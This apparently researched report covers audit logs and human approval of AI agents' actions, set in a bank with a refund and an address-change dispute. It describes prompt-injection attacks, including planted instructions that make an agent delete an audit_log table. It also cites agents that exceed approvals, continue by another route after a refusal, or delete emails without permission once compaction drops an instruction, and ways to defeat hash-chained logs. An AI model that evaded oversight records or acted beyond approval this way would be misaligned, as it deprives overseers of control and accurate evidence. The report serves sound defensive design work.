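| FINRA Rule 3110 | A supervisory system suited to the business | Review, partly selected by risk | For messages: reviewer, item, date, resulting action |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone able to change the decision | Meaningful involvement, if the firm denies that the decision is solely automated | No list of fields, but the firm must be able to demonstrate compliance |

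### What an approval record needs

The manager's approval of the 500-euro refund shows what a useful record would contain. No single rule requires all of these entries.

| Question | Entry for the refund | Problem if the entry is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who approved it? | The manager, through her own account | The bank knows only that someone in her department agreed |
| Under what authority? | Her refund limit of 1,000 euros, in force that day | Nobody can tell whether she was allowed to approve it |
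| What was she shown? | The customer, amount, reason and receiving account | She may have approved something the screen did not reveal |
| What did she allow? | One payment of 500 euros to that account | The agent may treat the approval as covering the address change |
| For how long? | Until the end of that day | The agent may use an old approval after the facts have changed |
| How often was it used? | Once, with the payment's identifier | The agent may pay the refund twice on one approval |

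The OWASP security standard quoted in *Agentic process evidence* covers part of this list: the approver's identity, the time, the action's parameters and the outcome. Shah and Kathrotia add the responsible person or organisation, an approval identifier and a count of how many times the agent has executed the approval. The harness has to store that count where restoring a session can't reset it.

An auditor also needs evidence that the manager's authority was valid. In *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, Janssen (2026) points out that a log can record the use of delegated authority without showing whether that authority was still valid. The auditor needs to know when the bank granted the authority, what it covered and whether anyone had revoked it before the manager used it.

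Storing what the manager saw matters because approval screens can be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of incidents involving agents and files, and found 31 in which the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. One prompt asked the user to allow `python3 setup.py`, which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. A record that the user approved this command would not show that the user had agreed to the result.

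An agent can also exceed a genuine approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a software reviewer that approves or blocks the actions of the company's coding agent. The reviewer missed 17 per cent of 52 real actions that went beyond what users had authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, it identified the danger but treated an earlier, narrower instruction as consent. For example, a user's request to clean up a proposed code change did not authorise overwriting the project's history.

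The record should include refusals too. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route. If the manager refuses a refund and the agent issues a voucher instead, a log of only approvals would not show the conflict.

### Approvals missing from existing agent logs

Shah and Kathrotia's remark about missing approvals is based on a study by Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*. Without running any agents, they took recorded runs from three collections that researchers use to test agent security and analyzed them with MonPoly, a program that checks sequences of events against logical rules.

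Their five rules covered destructive actions, removal of protections, payments, sending data out, and changes to devices or settings. Each required an earlier approval or similar confirmation. The rule for destructive actions was:

□ ∀a (destructive(a) → ◆ approved(a))

In words, at every point in the run (□) and for every item a, if the agent takes a destructive action on a, an approval for a must have occurred earlier (◆).

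AgentDojo is a collection of simulated office, banking and travel tasks in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads, to steer it into harmful tool calls. The rules flagged 70.1 per cent of the successful attacks on agents using the model GPT-4o. They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3 per cent), mainly because the logs were missing information. Explicit approvals appeared in none of 6,899 AgentDojo runs, 6 of 483 runs in STAC (a collection of multi-step attacks) and 2 of 571 records in R-Judge (a set of agent records labelled safe or unsafe). None of the collections had real timestamps. Where the checker found no approval, it flagged any payment or deletion, even a legitimate one. It flagged 79.2 per cent of harmless runs in AgentDojo's banking tasks.

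The AgentDojo runs contain no approvals to find, because each has only one user message, after which the agent works alone. Kekatos and colleagues also examined 1,980 runs from τ-bench, a set of simulated airline and shop conversations in which the agent must get the customer's confirmation before changing records. In 52.5 per cent of those runs, the customer gave explicit permission before the change. The 29.3 per cent figure therefore describes collections built to study attacks, and is a poor guide to how many false alarms a bank with proper approval records would get.

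Even in τ-bench, the customer's permission appears only in the conversation, and none of the 26 tools records an approval. *Canonical Procedural Actions* (2026), which presents a method for labelling the steps in agent transcripts, found that a customer's reply may supply a value, make a choice or authorise a change, and that the transcript often doesn't show which. If an agent asks, "Refund to the card ending 4410?" and the customer replies "yes", the customer may have approved the refund or only identified the card.

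A structured entry can also mislead. In one STAC run, the agent called a tool named `confirm_for_deletion` before deleting something, and the checker accepted this as an approval, although the tool's name is not evidence that a person confirmed anything. Kekatos and colleagues propose that a rule accept an approval only for the exact payee and amount, and that each log entry include an approval identifier, a real timestamp and the state before and after the action. Recording the state before the action would also give the bank the old address, A.

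### Whether Article 12 requires records of human involvement

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, argues that logs of system events are not enough to comply with the Act when people and AI work together. Its argument runs as follows:

1. Article 12 requires logs that make it possible to trace the system's operation, monitor it after sale, identify risks and oversee it in use.
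2. Current logs concentrate on system events, such as inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors.
3. In high-risk work shared by people and AI, many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation, oversight that nobody exercises, or misunderstandings that nobody notices or corrects.
4. A log of system events can omit these breakdowns even if it records every output correctly.
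5. Such a log therefore falls short of Article 12 for this kind of work.

The paper proposes a minimum schema with six kinds of entry. For the lending agent, they could look like this:

| Entry | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Authority transition | The agent passes an application to the loan officer |
| Declared and observed system role | The bank calls the agent an adviser, but officers follow every recommendation |
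| Oversight checkpoint | The officer opens the file and decides |
| Repair episode | She corrects an income figure that the agent misread |
| Grounding signal | She confirms that she and the agent mean the same applicant |
| Final decision ownership | The officer, by name, owns the refusal |

The paper illustrates the schema with an invented hiring workflow and with *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 decision by a British Columbia tribunal. Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about fares after his grandmother died. It told him he could claim the reduced bereavement fare after travelling, which contradicted the airline's policy. Air Canada refused the claim and suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation.

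The case fits the schema's entries on system role and decision ownership because the chatbot was in practice telling customers the fare rules, and the airline denied responsibility for its answer. The case gives less support to the claim about logs, since Moffatt's screenshot of the conversation, an ordinary record, was enough to establish what the chatbot had told him. The dispute also arose under Canadian law and did not involve a high-risk system under the AI Act.

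The main objection to the argument is that Article 12 requires less. Its separate requirement to identify the people who verify biometric matches would be largely unnecessary if it already required every high-risk system to log oversight checkpoints and decision owners. Janssen also wants richer records, but does not claim that Article 12 requires them and treats Article 14 as the stronger basis. A bank that cannot show whether an officer had the authority and time to intervene will struggle to prove that effective oversight was possible.

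*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) takes a position in between, treating the ability to reconstruct the chain of authorisation as a legal obligation for some high-risk agents but acknowledging that no regulation requires its particular design. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) sets a much lower standard, treating a logged human decision to approve or reject an action as exactly the oversight envisioned in the Act. That view overlooks the word "effectively" in Article 14, because a click alone does not make oversight effective.

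The ICML argument is stronger for particular systems than as a general reading of Article 12. If the lending agent's main danger is that officers approve its refusals without properly reviewing them, a record of how they handle those refusals helps identify a risk, so Article 12 plausibly covers that record. For an agent that works without human review, the list of checkpoints would be empty and would add little.

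### How often people approve without checking

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of its permission requests, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone does not show carelessness. Users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans, which suggests that they think harder about a whole plan than about a single command.

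Anthropic also commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to publish the result, because it was making its automatic reviewer the default. That reviewer blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

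In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. Participants asked to approve each action let through 96 of 238 excessive actions, or 40.3 per cent. Another group first set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never", and let through even more. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the excessive actions when asked.

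Careful-looking behaviour doesn't prove that someone made a useful check either. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced a defect without any visible error. Participants often missed these defects while feeling highly confident, and some ran general checks that could not have revealed them. The paper therefore distinguishes feeling attentive and visibly doing something from evaluating the work in a way that could expose the fault. An approval log can record that someone clicked a button, but it usually can't show whether they evaluated the work in this way.

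People can approve fewer actions by hand without overseeing the agent less. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic data suggesting that experienced users auto-approve actions more often but also interrupt the agent more often. A bank that counted only approvals would miss these interruptions, which may be better evidence that somebody was paying attention.

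### Two hundred approvals in an hour

Suppose the loan officer approves 200 of the agent's actions in one hour, so she has an average of 18 seconds for each. Every entry still correctly shows her name, her authority, what was on the screen, what she allowed, when the approval expired and that the agent used it once.

The log proves that the reviewer gave 200 approvals, but whether she oversaw the actions depends on what they were. Eighteen seconds per approval could be enough for ten-euro refunds if the purchase, the return and the amount were on one screen. She cannot have read a ten-page file for each loan refusal in that time.

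Part 11 would not invalidate such rapid approvals if they were signatures in a trial database. It expressly allows a person to sign several times in one continuous session, using full credentials for the first signature and only part of them for the rest. A securities examiner would find the reviewer, item and date in every entry, but could still doubt that a review took place, because opening an item is not enough to count as reviewing it.

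For loan refusals, the AI Act issue is the bank's conduct more than the officer's. If the "necessary support" required by Article 26(2) includes enough time, which seems a fair reading, the bank failed to provide it when it gave her 200 files an hour. Under the GDPR, a refused applicant could argue that the decision was in substance solely automated, and the log's accurate timestamps would support that argument.

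The bank could also record how long each file was open, but keeping a file open for a long time doesn't prove that the officer evaluated it, and such monitoring intrudes on her privacy. A better test would be to occasionally show her a planted refusal that contradicts the file, make sure it can never take effect, and count how many she catches. If she approves nine out of ten, her other approvals are poor evidence of oversight, however complete their records are.

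The record should describe what the officer did. If she examined 20 refunds and released the other 180 because they met the same conditions, the bank should log one batch approval with the sample and the conditions, rather than 200 individual reviews. If software approves the small refunds, the bank should log that software and its version as the approver. The officer could then spend her hour reviewing twelve loan refusals at five minutes each.

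## Log integrity and the duty to erase personal data

A log has integrity if nobody has altered it since the harness wrote it, or if any alteration would show. It is complete if it contains every event it should, and true if its entries match what happened. A log can have integrity without being complete or true. If the harness of the bank's customer service agent crashes after paying a refund but before recording it, the refund will be missing from the log, and a check for tampering won't detect the gap. If the mail server rejects an email to the customer but the model's output says it was sent, and the harness logs that output as a record of what happened, the entry will be false even though nobody has altered it.

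The bank needs a separate test to check that the log is complete. *Mandato* (2026), a design for enforcing signed permissions on agents' actions, plans a test that deliberately causes restarts and outages, counts the calls that reach the tools during them, and checks what share of those calls have a log record. Its target is 100 per cent, and it treats any gap as a defect. No results have been published yet. To check that an entry is true, the bank needs a source outside the log, such as its payment ledger.

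### Four levels of integrity

Nian and colleagues rank log protection on a four-level scale. The last column shows how each level applies when an employee changes a logged refund from 900 to 500 euros.

| Level | Protection | Effect on the employee's change |
|---|---|---|
| 0, none | No means of verification | Nobody can detect it |
| 1, append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography binds each one | The storage software may block it, but an auditor has to trust that software |
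| 2, hash-chained | Each entry is linked to the one before it by a hash | Later entries stop matching, unless the employee recomputes them |
| 3, signed | Entries or batches carry digital signatures that outsiders can verify | The signature fails, unless the employee can use the signing key |

A signature protects an entry only after it is signed. If the bank signs each day's log at midnight, an entry that someone altered at three that afternoon still gets a valid signature. Nian and colleagues therefore warn that signing an old log cannot show that nobody altered it earlier.

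### A hash chain worked by hand

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. Aegis, an open-source system that checks and logs agents' tool calls, uses the hash function SHA-256. Yuan, Su and Zhao (2026), in *AEGIS*, give this formula for linking the entries:

hₙ = SHA-256(dₙ ‖ hₙ₋₁)

Each entry's hash (hₙ) is computed from its content (dₙ) joined to the previous entry's hash (hₙ₋₁). SHA-256 is too laborious to compute by hand, so this example uses a toy function that adds the amount in the entry to ten times the previous hash, divides the sum by 97 and keeps the remainder. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

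A manager approves a refund of 500 euros, the agent pays 900 by mistake, and it then pays another customer 40.

- Entry 1, approval of 500: 500 + 10 × 0 = 500, remainder 15
- Entry 2, payment of 900: 900 + 10 × 15 = 1,050, remainder 80
- Entry 3, payment of 40: 40 + 10 × 80 = 840, remainder 64

An employee hides the overpayment by changing 900 to 500 in entry 2. An auditor recomputes the hash as 500 + 150 = 650, which leaves a remainder of 68 and does not match the stored 80. If the employee also replaces the 80 with 68, entry 3 no longer matches, because 40 + 680 = 720 leaves 41 and the log has 64. But the employee can replace the 64 with 41 too. The hashes are then 15, 68 and 41, all consistent with the entries, so an auditor who has only this file cannot detect the change.

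The auditor can detect the change by checking the log against a copy of the last hash kept where the employee could not reach it. If the bank sent the number 64 to an outside party the night before, the auditor will see that it doesn't match the 41 now in the log. One number is enough to protect all three entries because a changed hash alters every hash after it. The toy function has another weakness, since changing 900 to 803 would leave the hash at 80. SHA-256 is designed so that nobody can feasibly find two inputs with the same hash.

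Signatures also stop this employee, who cannot sign the new hashes without the private key, but an operator who holds the key can recompute the whole chain and sign it again. Aegis signs each record with a separate key for each agent, so a bank using it would need to keep those keys away from staff who can edit the log. Who holds the key matters as much as the signature, but the top level of Nian and colleagues' scale does not specify this.

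Deleting entries from the end is easier still. Without entry 3, the chain of 15 and 80 is still valid. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026), a design for agents that work across organisations, tested this on its own signed log. The check detected forged signatures and changes to an entry's identity, model, timestamp, tool or arguments. It missed deletions from the end because nothing recorded how long the chain should be. Signed, hash-chained logs reliably detect deletions only when the entries come from the middle, although Shah and Kathrotia write that such logs detect deletions. The outside party should therefore store the number of entries along with the last hash, and update both often, because entries written since the last copy are unprotected.

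### Who writes the log and where

An agent's model should not write its own audit log because, according to Shah and Kathrotia, it may misreport what it read or why it acted. In their design, harness code writes a record each time data passes between the model and a tool, memory or another store. The code appends each record to the control store, which the agent cannot modify.

Yuan and colleagues illustrate the danger of keeping the log where the agent can access it. A user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback in which an attacker has planted instructions. The agent responds with a database command that reads the user table and then deletes the `audit_log` table. If the agent's database account has permission to delete that table, a single tool call destroys the evidence of the attack.

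Even a harness can record false information if it relies on text returned by a tool. In the log study by Kekatos and colleagues, one planted line about where content came from defeated a simple check on most of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Shah and Kathrotia report that tying each tool result to the call that requested it closed this gap. The harness can then identify the source from the call it made, without relying on the text of a web page that is falsely labeled as the bank's customer database.

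An attacker may still steer the agent towards a tool or connection that the harness doesn't log, or flood the harness with events until it drops some. Aegis also doesn't cover calls made outside the software it monitors. The bank can reduce the risk by making its payment system reject any request that did not come through the logged route. Shah and Kathrotia also exclude attacks by an operator who can rewrite the protected storage, so the bank would still need a copy of the log held outside the bank to satisfy a customer who distrusts it.

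### The measured cost of Aegis

Aegis holds each tool call until it has scanned the arguments and checked them against the operator's policies. Over 1,000 consecutive calls on a local installation, this added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call (8.1 in a chart in the same paper). The delay exceeded 14.7 milliseconds for 5 per cent of calls and 23.1 milliseconds for 1 per cent. Either median is small compared with the 1 to 30 seconds a model typically takes to respond.

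The time covers extracting the arguments, the network round trip, classification and policy checks. Yuan and colleagues do not list signing or storing the record among the timed steps, so the result may be a better measure of screening time than of logging time. Other measurements suggest that the cryptography takes little time. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* took an average of about 174 microseconds to run all its checks on a request with one tool call, on one laptop without heavy load. Most of that time was spent verifying signatures.

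Writing log records permanently to storage can take longer than computing their hashes. *Governed MCP* (2026), which builds tool checks into an operating system, estimates that waiting for each record to be written would take about one millisecond. Its current design postpones this step, so a crash could lose the latest entries, which are often the ones an investigator wants most.

Yuan and colleagues also ran Aegis on 500 harmless calls, and it wrongly flagged six, or 1.2 per cent. All six were legitimate database queries that joined conditions with "or", a pattern that also appears in attacks. This rate measures screening errors, not how accurately Aegis logs. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set that its developers assembled. Nian and colleagues, two of whom helped to build Aegis, rely on these same results.

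### A log the customer can check

*Halo-record* (Zorz, 2026) describes an open-source Python package by Brian Kuan that records an agent's tool calls, model calls, data access and approvals. The package writes each action as one line in an append-only file, with a hash of the previous line. A company that buys an agent service can check the file without a key, an account or the seller's permission.

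The package alone does not solve the problem of the recomputed chain. Kuan proposes a witness, an outside party that periodically stores the number of records and the latest hash. He plans to fund the project by running such a service. If the seller runs the witness, the customer gains nothing. So far, most users are engineers and security researchers trying the package out.

For each call, Halo-record stores hashes and a summary, never the raw arguments. It removes secrets and personal data from the summary by looking for common formats, so it could miss personal details in an unusual format, such as a remark about a customer's illness. Leaving out the raw arguments protects customers but limits what an investigator can recover. In the address dispute, the log could help confirm that the agent wrote B if someone supplied B for comparison, but nobody could read the old address, A, from its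 hash.

### Long retention against minimisation and erasure

The GDPR allows an organisation to process only the personal data it needs for its purpose, a principle called data minimisation. The organisation must also erase the data when the purpose has ended and any legal retention period has expired. People can ask for earlier erasure in several situations, such as when the organisation no longer needs their data. An auditor, however, would rather have every prompt and tool result kept for years. Nian and colleagues acknowledge this conflict and list redaction and limited access among the possible solutions, but they have not shown which ones would keep a log detailed enough for an audit.

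Laws that require long retention rarely require keeping the whole conversation. A bank may have to keep the record of a refund for years, but that does not justify keeping the customer's remarks about her divorce from the same chat. Erasing data also breaks the hash chain. If the bank blanks out entry 2 in the example to comply with an erasure request, the chain breaks just as it would if an employee had covered up the overpayment.

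The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has addressed erasure for blockchains, which are hash chains that many parties copy and jointly extend. Its *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) state that technical impossibility does not excuse non-compliance with the GDPR. An organisation that did not plan for deletion may have to delete the whole chain. In its reply to public comments, the EDPB (2026) lists the view that immutability overrides the GDPR among the misinterpretations in those comments.

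Part of the EDPB guidelines does not apply to a blockchain that one organisation runs for itself, such as one holding a bank's audit log. The EDPB still expects the organisation to assess whether it needs the blockchain, and suggests that the same protective measures could help. It also recommends other tools where strong integrity is unnecessary. A bank can usually get the tamper-evidence it needs from an ordinary hash chain with an outside witness, without spreading customer data across a blockchain.

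### Ways to make a protected log erasable

The simplest remedy is to log references instead of content. The log entry contains the time, the tool, a record number and a fingerprint of the content, while the addresses are in a separate store. If the bank deletes the addresses, the chain still verifies. The EDPB prefers this arrangement for blockchains, but the GDPR still applies to the separate store and to any customer identifier left in the log. After deletion, an auditor can see that the agent changed something but not what, so the entry no longer helps anyone reverse the change.

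The fingerprint also needs protection, because someone can work out the address behind an ordinary hash by hashing every address in a city and looking for a match. A keyed hash adds a secret key, so only someone with the key can make the comparison. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for fixed identifiers, with full text in an encrypted or access-controlled store. The EDPB still treats a keyed hash as personal data while someone can link it to a person. Deleting the key should break that link if the key has not leaked and the algorithm remains secure. But if a bank used one key for all its customers, deleting it for one customer would leave the bank unable to check the hashes for the rest.

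A cryptographic commitment works similarly. It combines the data with a random secret, and in a "perfectly hiding" scheme no one can learn anything about the data from the result alone, however much computing power they have. Once the bank deletes the data and the secret, what remains in the log can't be used to identify anyone.

Alternatively, the bank could encrypt each customer's content with a separate key and destroy the key when the content should be erased. This is particularly useful for backups and for storage that cannot be overwritten, because destroying one key makes every encrypted copy unreadable. It fails if a copy of the key survives in a backup or with a supplier. The EDPB adds that encrypted data is still personal data and that any encryption may eventually be broken, so this is a weak solution for a log that the bank keeps indefinitely.

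It is uncertain whether these measures legally count as erasure. In its blockchain guidelines, the EDPB accepts anonymising data instead of deleting it, but also advises against putting even encrypted or hashed personal data on a blockchain. Slaughter and May's *EDPB finalises guidelines on GDPR and blockchain*, a law firm's commentary, criticises the final guidelines for not explaining when encryption or hashing makes data anonymous.

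The answer may also depend on who holds the data. Under the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a consultation draft, data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another that has no realistic way to identify anyone. A witness with only hashes might therefore hold anonymous data. If the witness stores the hashes on the bank's behalf, however, the draft assesses them from the bank's position, so they are personal data as long as the bank can link them to a customer.

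Legal exemptions let the bank keep the data, which avoids the technical problem. Article 17(3) of the GDPR removes the right to erasure when processing is necessary to comply with a legal obligation, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. For example, the EDPB notes that EU anti-money-laundering law requires banks to keep identification and transaction data for at least five years after a customer relationship ends. The exemption covers only the data the law requires, and only for that period. The obligation must also come from the EU or a member state, so an American record-keeping rule would not be enough by itself.

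People also have a right to have wrong data corrected. The EDPB says that an organisation can sometimes satisfy this right by adding an entry that cancels the earlier one. This suits the address dispute, because the bank can log the change back to A without altering the record that the agent once wrote B.

### An erasure request during an investigation

The customer whose address changed from A to B closes her account and asks the bank to erase everything about her. The bank is still investigating whether the agent acted on a message from a fraudster.

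The bank first has to find out who sent the request. If a fraudster supplied address B, the same person may have replaced the email address and now want the evidence destroyed. The GDPR lets an organisation ask for more information when it reasonably doubts a requester's identity. The bank should contact the customer through details it held before the disputed change.

If the request is genuine, the investigation does not entitle the bank to keep everything. It can refuse to erase data that it needs for a likely legal claim, by the customer or against the fraudster, or that the law requires it to retain. An internal review aimed only at improving the agent's instructions would not normally qualify. A reasonable division could look like this:

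| Record | During the investigation | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Refund in the ledger | Keep | Keep until the legal period ends |
| Manager's approval and the tool calls, with addresses A and B | Keep, with access for investigators only | Erase the content when neither a claim nor a retention law requires it |
| Parts of the conversation about her health | Erase, unless they explain what the agent did | Erase whatever remains |
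| Note in the agent's memory that she lives at B | Copy it as evidence, then remove it from the memory | Erase the copy |
| Duplicate traces that engineers used for debugging | Erase, if they add no evidence | Nothing remains |

The customer may be better off if the bank keeps some of these records. If fraudsters used address B to open accounts in her name, the log may be her best evidence. Under Article 18, she can ask the bank to restrict the data instead of erasing it, for example while the bank checks whether B was accurate, or if she needs the data for a legal claim. The bank could then store the data but, without her consent, use it only for limited purposes such as legal claims. The bank normally has one month to answer her request. If it refuses, it must explain why and tell her that she can complain to the data protection authority.

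To make this division possible, the bank should log each message as its own entry and encrypt the evidence under a different key from the rest. If one key encrypted all her data, destroying that key would erase the evidence along with the remarks about her health. If the harness stored the whole conversation as a single entry, removing those remarks would change the entry's hash. The bank must also suspend automatic deletion for the relevant sessions, because the agent's logs could otherwise expire before the investigation ends.

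Each erasure should produce a new log entry with the time, the responsible employee, the legal reason and the numbers of the affected entries, but none of the erased content. An auditor who finds a fingerprint whose content is missing can use this entry to check whether the bank erased the content lawfully. The outside witness's copy of the latest hash helps show that nobody added this entry years later.

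## Conversation logs and explicit state as means of reconstruction

An unaltered log helps an investigator only if it contains the facts she needs. In the bank's case, these are the old address A, the scope of the manager's approval and the reason for the change. Her chances of finding them depend largely on whether the bank kept the agent's conversation, the current state of its records or a history of changes.

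### Three designs

In a transcript-only design, the bank stores only the conversation log from the run. The investigator infers the customer's address at a given moment from the messages and tool results up to that point.

Under a current-state design, the customer database holds one address per customer, and a new address overwrites the old one. Employees can quickly look up a customer's current address but not any earlier one.

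Event sourcing is an established pattern in data systems. The bank stores every change as an entry in an ordered event log and computes the state from that log:

Sₙ = f(Sₙ₋₁, eₙ)

Here Sₙ is the state after n events, eₙ is the nth event, and f is the update function, a fixed piece of code that determines how each type of event changes the state. Applying f to the starting state S₀ and then to events 1 to n in order gives the state after event n. For the bank's run, the calculation looks like this:

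| Event | Address | Approval | Refunded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | A | None | 0 euros |
| 1. The agent reads the account | A | None | 0 euros |
| 2. The agent sets the address to B | B | None | 0 euros |
| 3. The manager approves one refund of 500 euros | B | 500 euros, unused | 0 euros |
| 4. The agent pays the refund | B | 500 euros, used | 500 euros |
| 5. The agent emails the customer | B | 500 euros, used | 500 euros |

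The investigator finds the old address by computing the state after event 1. Event 2 doesn't need to mention A if the log starts from a state containing A and every change goes through the log. If an employee had changed the address to C directly in the database before the run, the calculation would wrongly give A. Recording the old value in event 2 as well would expose the mismatch.

A database with an audit trail also keeps old values, but the current record is authoritative and the trail is a by-product, so a bug can change the record without adding to the trail. With event sourcing, the software changes the record only by adding an event.

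### ESAA, ActiveGraph and L3M

*ESAA* (Dos Santos Filho, 2026) applies event sourcing to software projects. Agents have no permission to change the project directly. Instead, they return structured proposals, such as file edits, and a conventional program called the orchestrator checks each proposal's format and whether the agent may make that kind of change. The orchestrator then applies the edit, appends events to the log and recomputes a list of tasks. It verifies the list by rebuilding it from the first event and comparing the hashes of the two versions.

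The system passed this check on a small website (9 tasks, 49 events) and on a partly finished clinical dashboard, where four agents had produced 86 events in about 15 hours. The dashboard's log took up only about 15 kilobytes. However, the hash covers the task list, not the contents of the project's files, so a match doesn't prove that the code agrees with the log. Dos Santos Filho also states that the system records an event before any irreversible effect, but in the sequence described, the system applies file changes before it appends the events. A payment agent that worked in that order could crash after paying and leave no log entry.

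*The Log is the Agent* (Nakajima, 2026) describes ActiveGraph, an open-source system that records goals, rule changes, model calls and tool calls as events in a log. The software computes the agent's working data, a graph of objects and relations, from this log. Each event has an identifier, a type, its content, the actor, a time and, where applicable, a pointer to the event that triggered it.

In ActiveGraph's demonstration, agents research three companies for an investor. The run produces 671 events, from which the software computes 93 objects and 76 relations. A reader who doubts a revenue figure in the final memo can trace it to the source document and the model request that produced the claim. The demonstration runs on recorded responses. Nakajima offers it to illustrate the mechanism and does not measure whether the system does its tasks better than others. The software must process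 the whole log to rebuild the state, even for a run with a million events, which is a practical weakness.

In both systems, the model receives the conversation and the log records it. *L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) instead derives the conversation from the log. Only the harness writes to an agent's log, and it numbers each record and timestamps it to the millisecond. The records include the initial instructions, messages, tool calls, results and changes to the agent's permissions. Before each model call, the harness computes the model's input from these records.

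After compaction, a summary replaces the older messages in the conversation the harness builds for the model, but the originals stay in the log. If someone rewinds the agent to an earlier turn, the harness records the rewind in the log and leaves the retracted turns out of the conversation without deleting them. An investigator can therefore distinguish what happened from what was in the model's context when it acted. If a bank forbids refunds to new addresses and its agent pays one anyway, the log could show the instruction, the summary that omitted it and the payment that followed.

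L3M has two gaps that matter to an investigator. First, the harness adds short notes to each request to suit the model but does not log them, so the log alone can't reproduce the exact input. Second, an external action and the record of its result remain separate operations. If the harness crashes between them, the log shows that a payment was due to start but not whether it went through, and the bank has to check the payment system.

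### The refund under each design

| What the investigator needs | Transcript only | Current state only | Event sourcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old address A | Only if the agent read or received it before the change | No | Yes, if the log covers every change |
| Scope of the approval | Only if the harness put the approval into the conversation | Only if the bank keeps an approval record with amount, payee and expiry | Yes, if approvals are events with those fields |
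| Reason for the change | Often, in the customer's message | Only if the database has a field for it | Only if the event contains or points to the message |

The transcript probably contains A in this case, because the agent looked up the account first. If the agent had gone straight to the update, the transcript would not contain A. Even when A appears, it is the address at the time of the lookup, and a colleague could have corrected it before the agent wrote B.

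The approval is harder to recover from the transcript, since the harness can ask the manager without telling the model. A status field reading "approved" would hardly be better, because it doesn't show what the approval covers.

The transcript best shows why the agent made the change. If the customer wrote "I've moved to B", the investigator can read that message in context and see what the agent asked before acting on it. An event log can link the change to the message, but the link is useless if the bank never stored the message or has since erased it.

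If the bank stores each message as an event, as L3M does, it gets the strengths of both conversation logs and explicit state. The bank then mainly has to decide which facts get their own structured fields and which stay in free text.

### The case for explicit state

The argument for explicit state runs as follows:

1. An investigator needs to know what was true in the bank's systems, as well as what the agent and the customer wrote about them.
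2. A transcript mixes reports with facts.
3. Compaction can remove content from the conversation.
4. Some earlier values never enter the conversation at all.
5. Structured data that the harness or database writes at the time of a change can avoid all three problems.
6. The bank should therefore store state and its changes explicitly, and not rely on inferring them from the conversation.

The second premise is true but easy to overstate. Dos Santos Filho warns that an agent may believe it has fixed a bug while the actual system remains unchanged, and its transcript would contain a confident false report. But harnesses store tool results separately from the model's messages, so a careful reader can usually tell them apart. The problem remains when the tool's result is itself only a report, such as a mail tool's "queued" status, which does not confirm that anyone received the email.

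The third premise is a problem for reconstruction only if the bank keeps the compacted version and discards the original. But compaction can also change what the agent does next if it removes an instruction from the working context.

The fourth premise is the strongest. If A never entered the conversation, the most patient reader can't find it there.

The argument supports keeping a history of changes, whether the bank builds it through event sourcing or a reliable audit trail. It doesn't support every kind of explicit state. A database that overwrites A fails on the fourth point and does worse than a transcript that happens to include A.

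### Instructions lost in compaction

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested what happens to users' standing instructions when a harness shortens the conversation. They asked an agent to suggest emails to delete and told it "don't act until I tell you to". Once the conversation exceeded 100,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), the harness replaced it with a summary. A scripted user message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletion.

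In 100 sessions, no agent deleted an email before compaction, but agents deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions afterwards. Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. Agents deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 sessions that lost the instruction. Repeating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so agents still sometimes deleted emails when the instruction was in plain view.

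The larger test, ConPACT, inserted 15 different instructions into long conversations and checked whether they survived compaction. On average, the methods tested kept 17 per cent of the instructions. Two methods that don't write summaries with a language model kept almost none, while GPT-5.4-mini kept between 6.7 and 98 per cent, depending on the conditions. Length also made a large difference. In one set of conversations, retention reached about 90 per cent at 10,000 tokens but fell as the conversations grew longer.

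The standard test is harsh in some ways, because the instruction appears only once, at the start, and some of the long conversations are made by joining many unrelated ones, so little of the later text relates to it. Wang and colleagues therefore also examined 126 instructions that occurred naturally in software requests. Some agents had repeated these instructions while working, which helped preserve them, but no method kept more than 28.6 per cent of them.

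In the proposed remedy, a separate program extracts the standing instructions as a small piece of explicit state and adds them to the summary after each compaction. This kept over 90 per cent of the instructions in all three kinds of conversation. Asking the summariser to look out for instructions worked less well. In ordinary chats it kept less than 40 per cent, compared with 90.3 per cent for the separate program. The bank could store "ask a manager before every refund" in the same way. It could also make the payment system enforce the rule, so that a lost instruction would not lead to an unauthorised payment.

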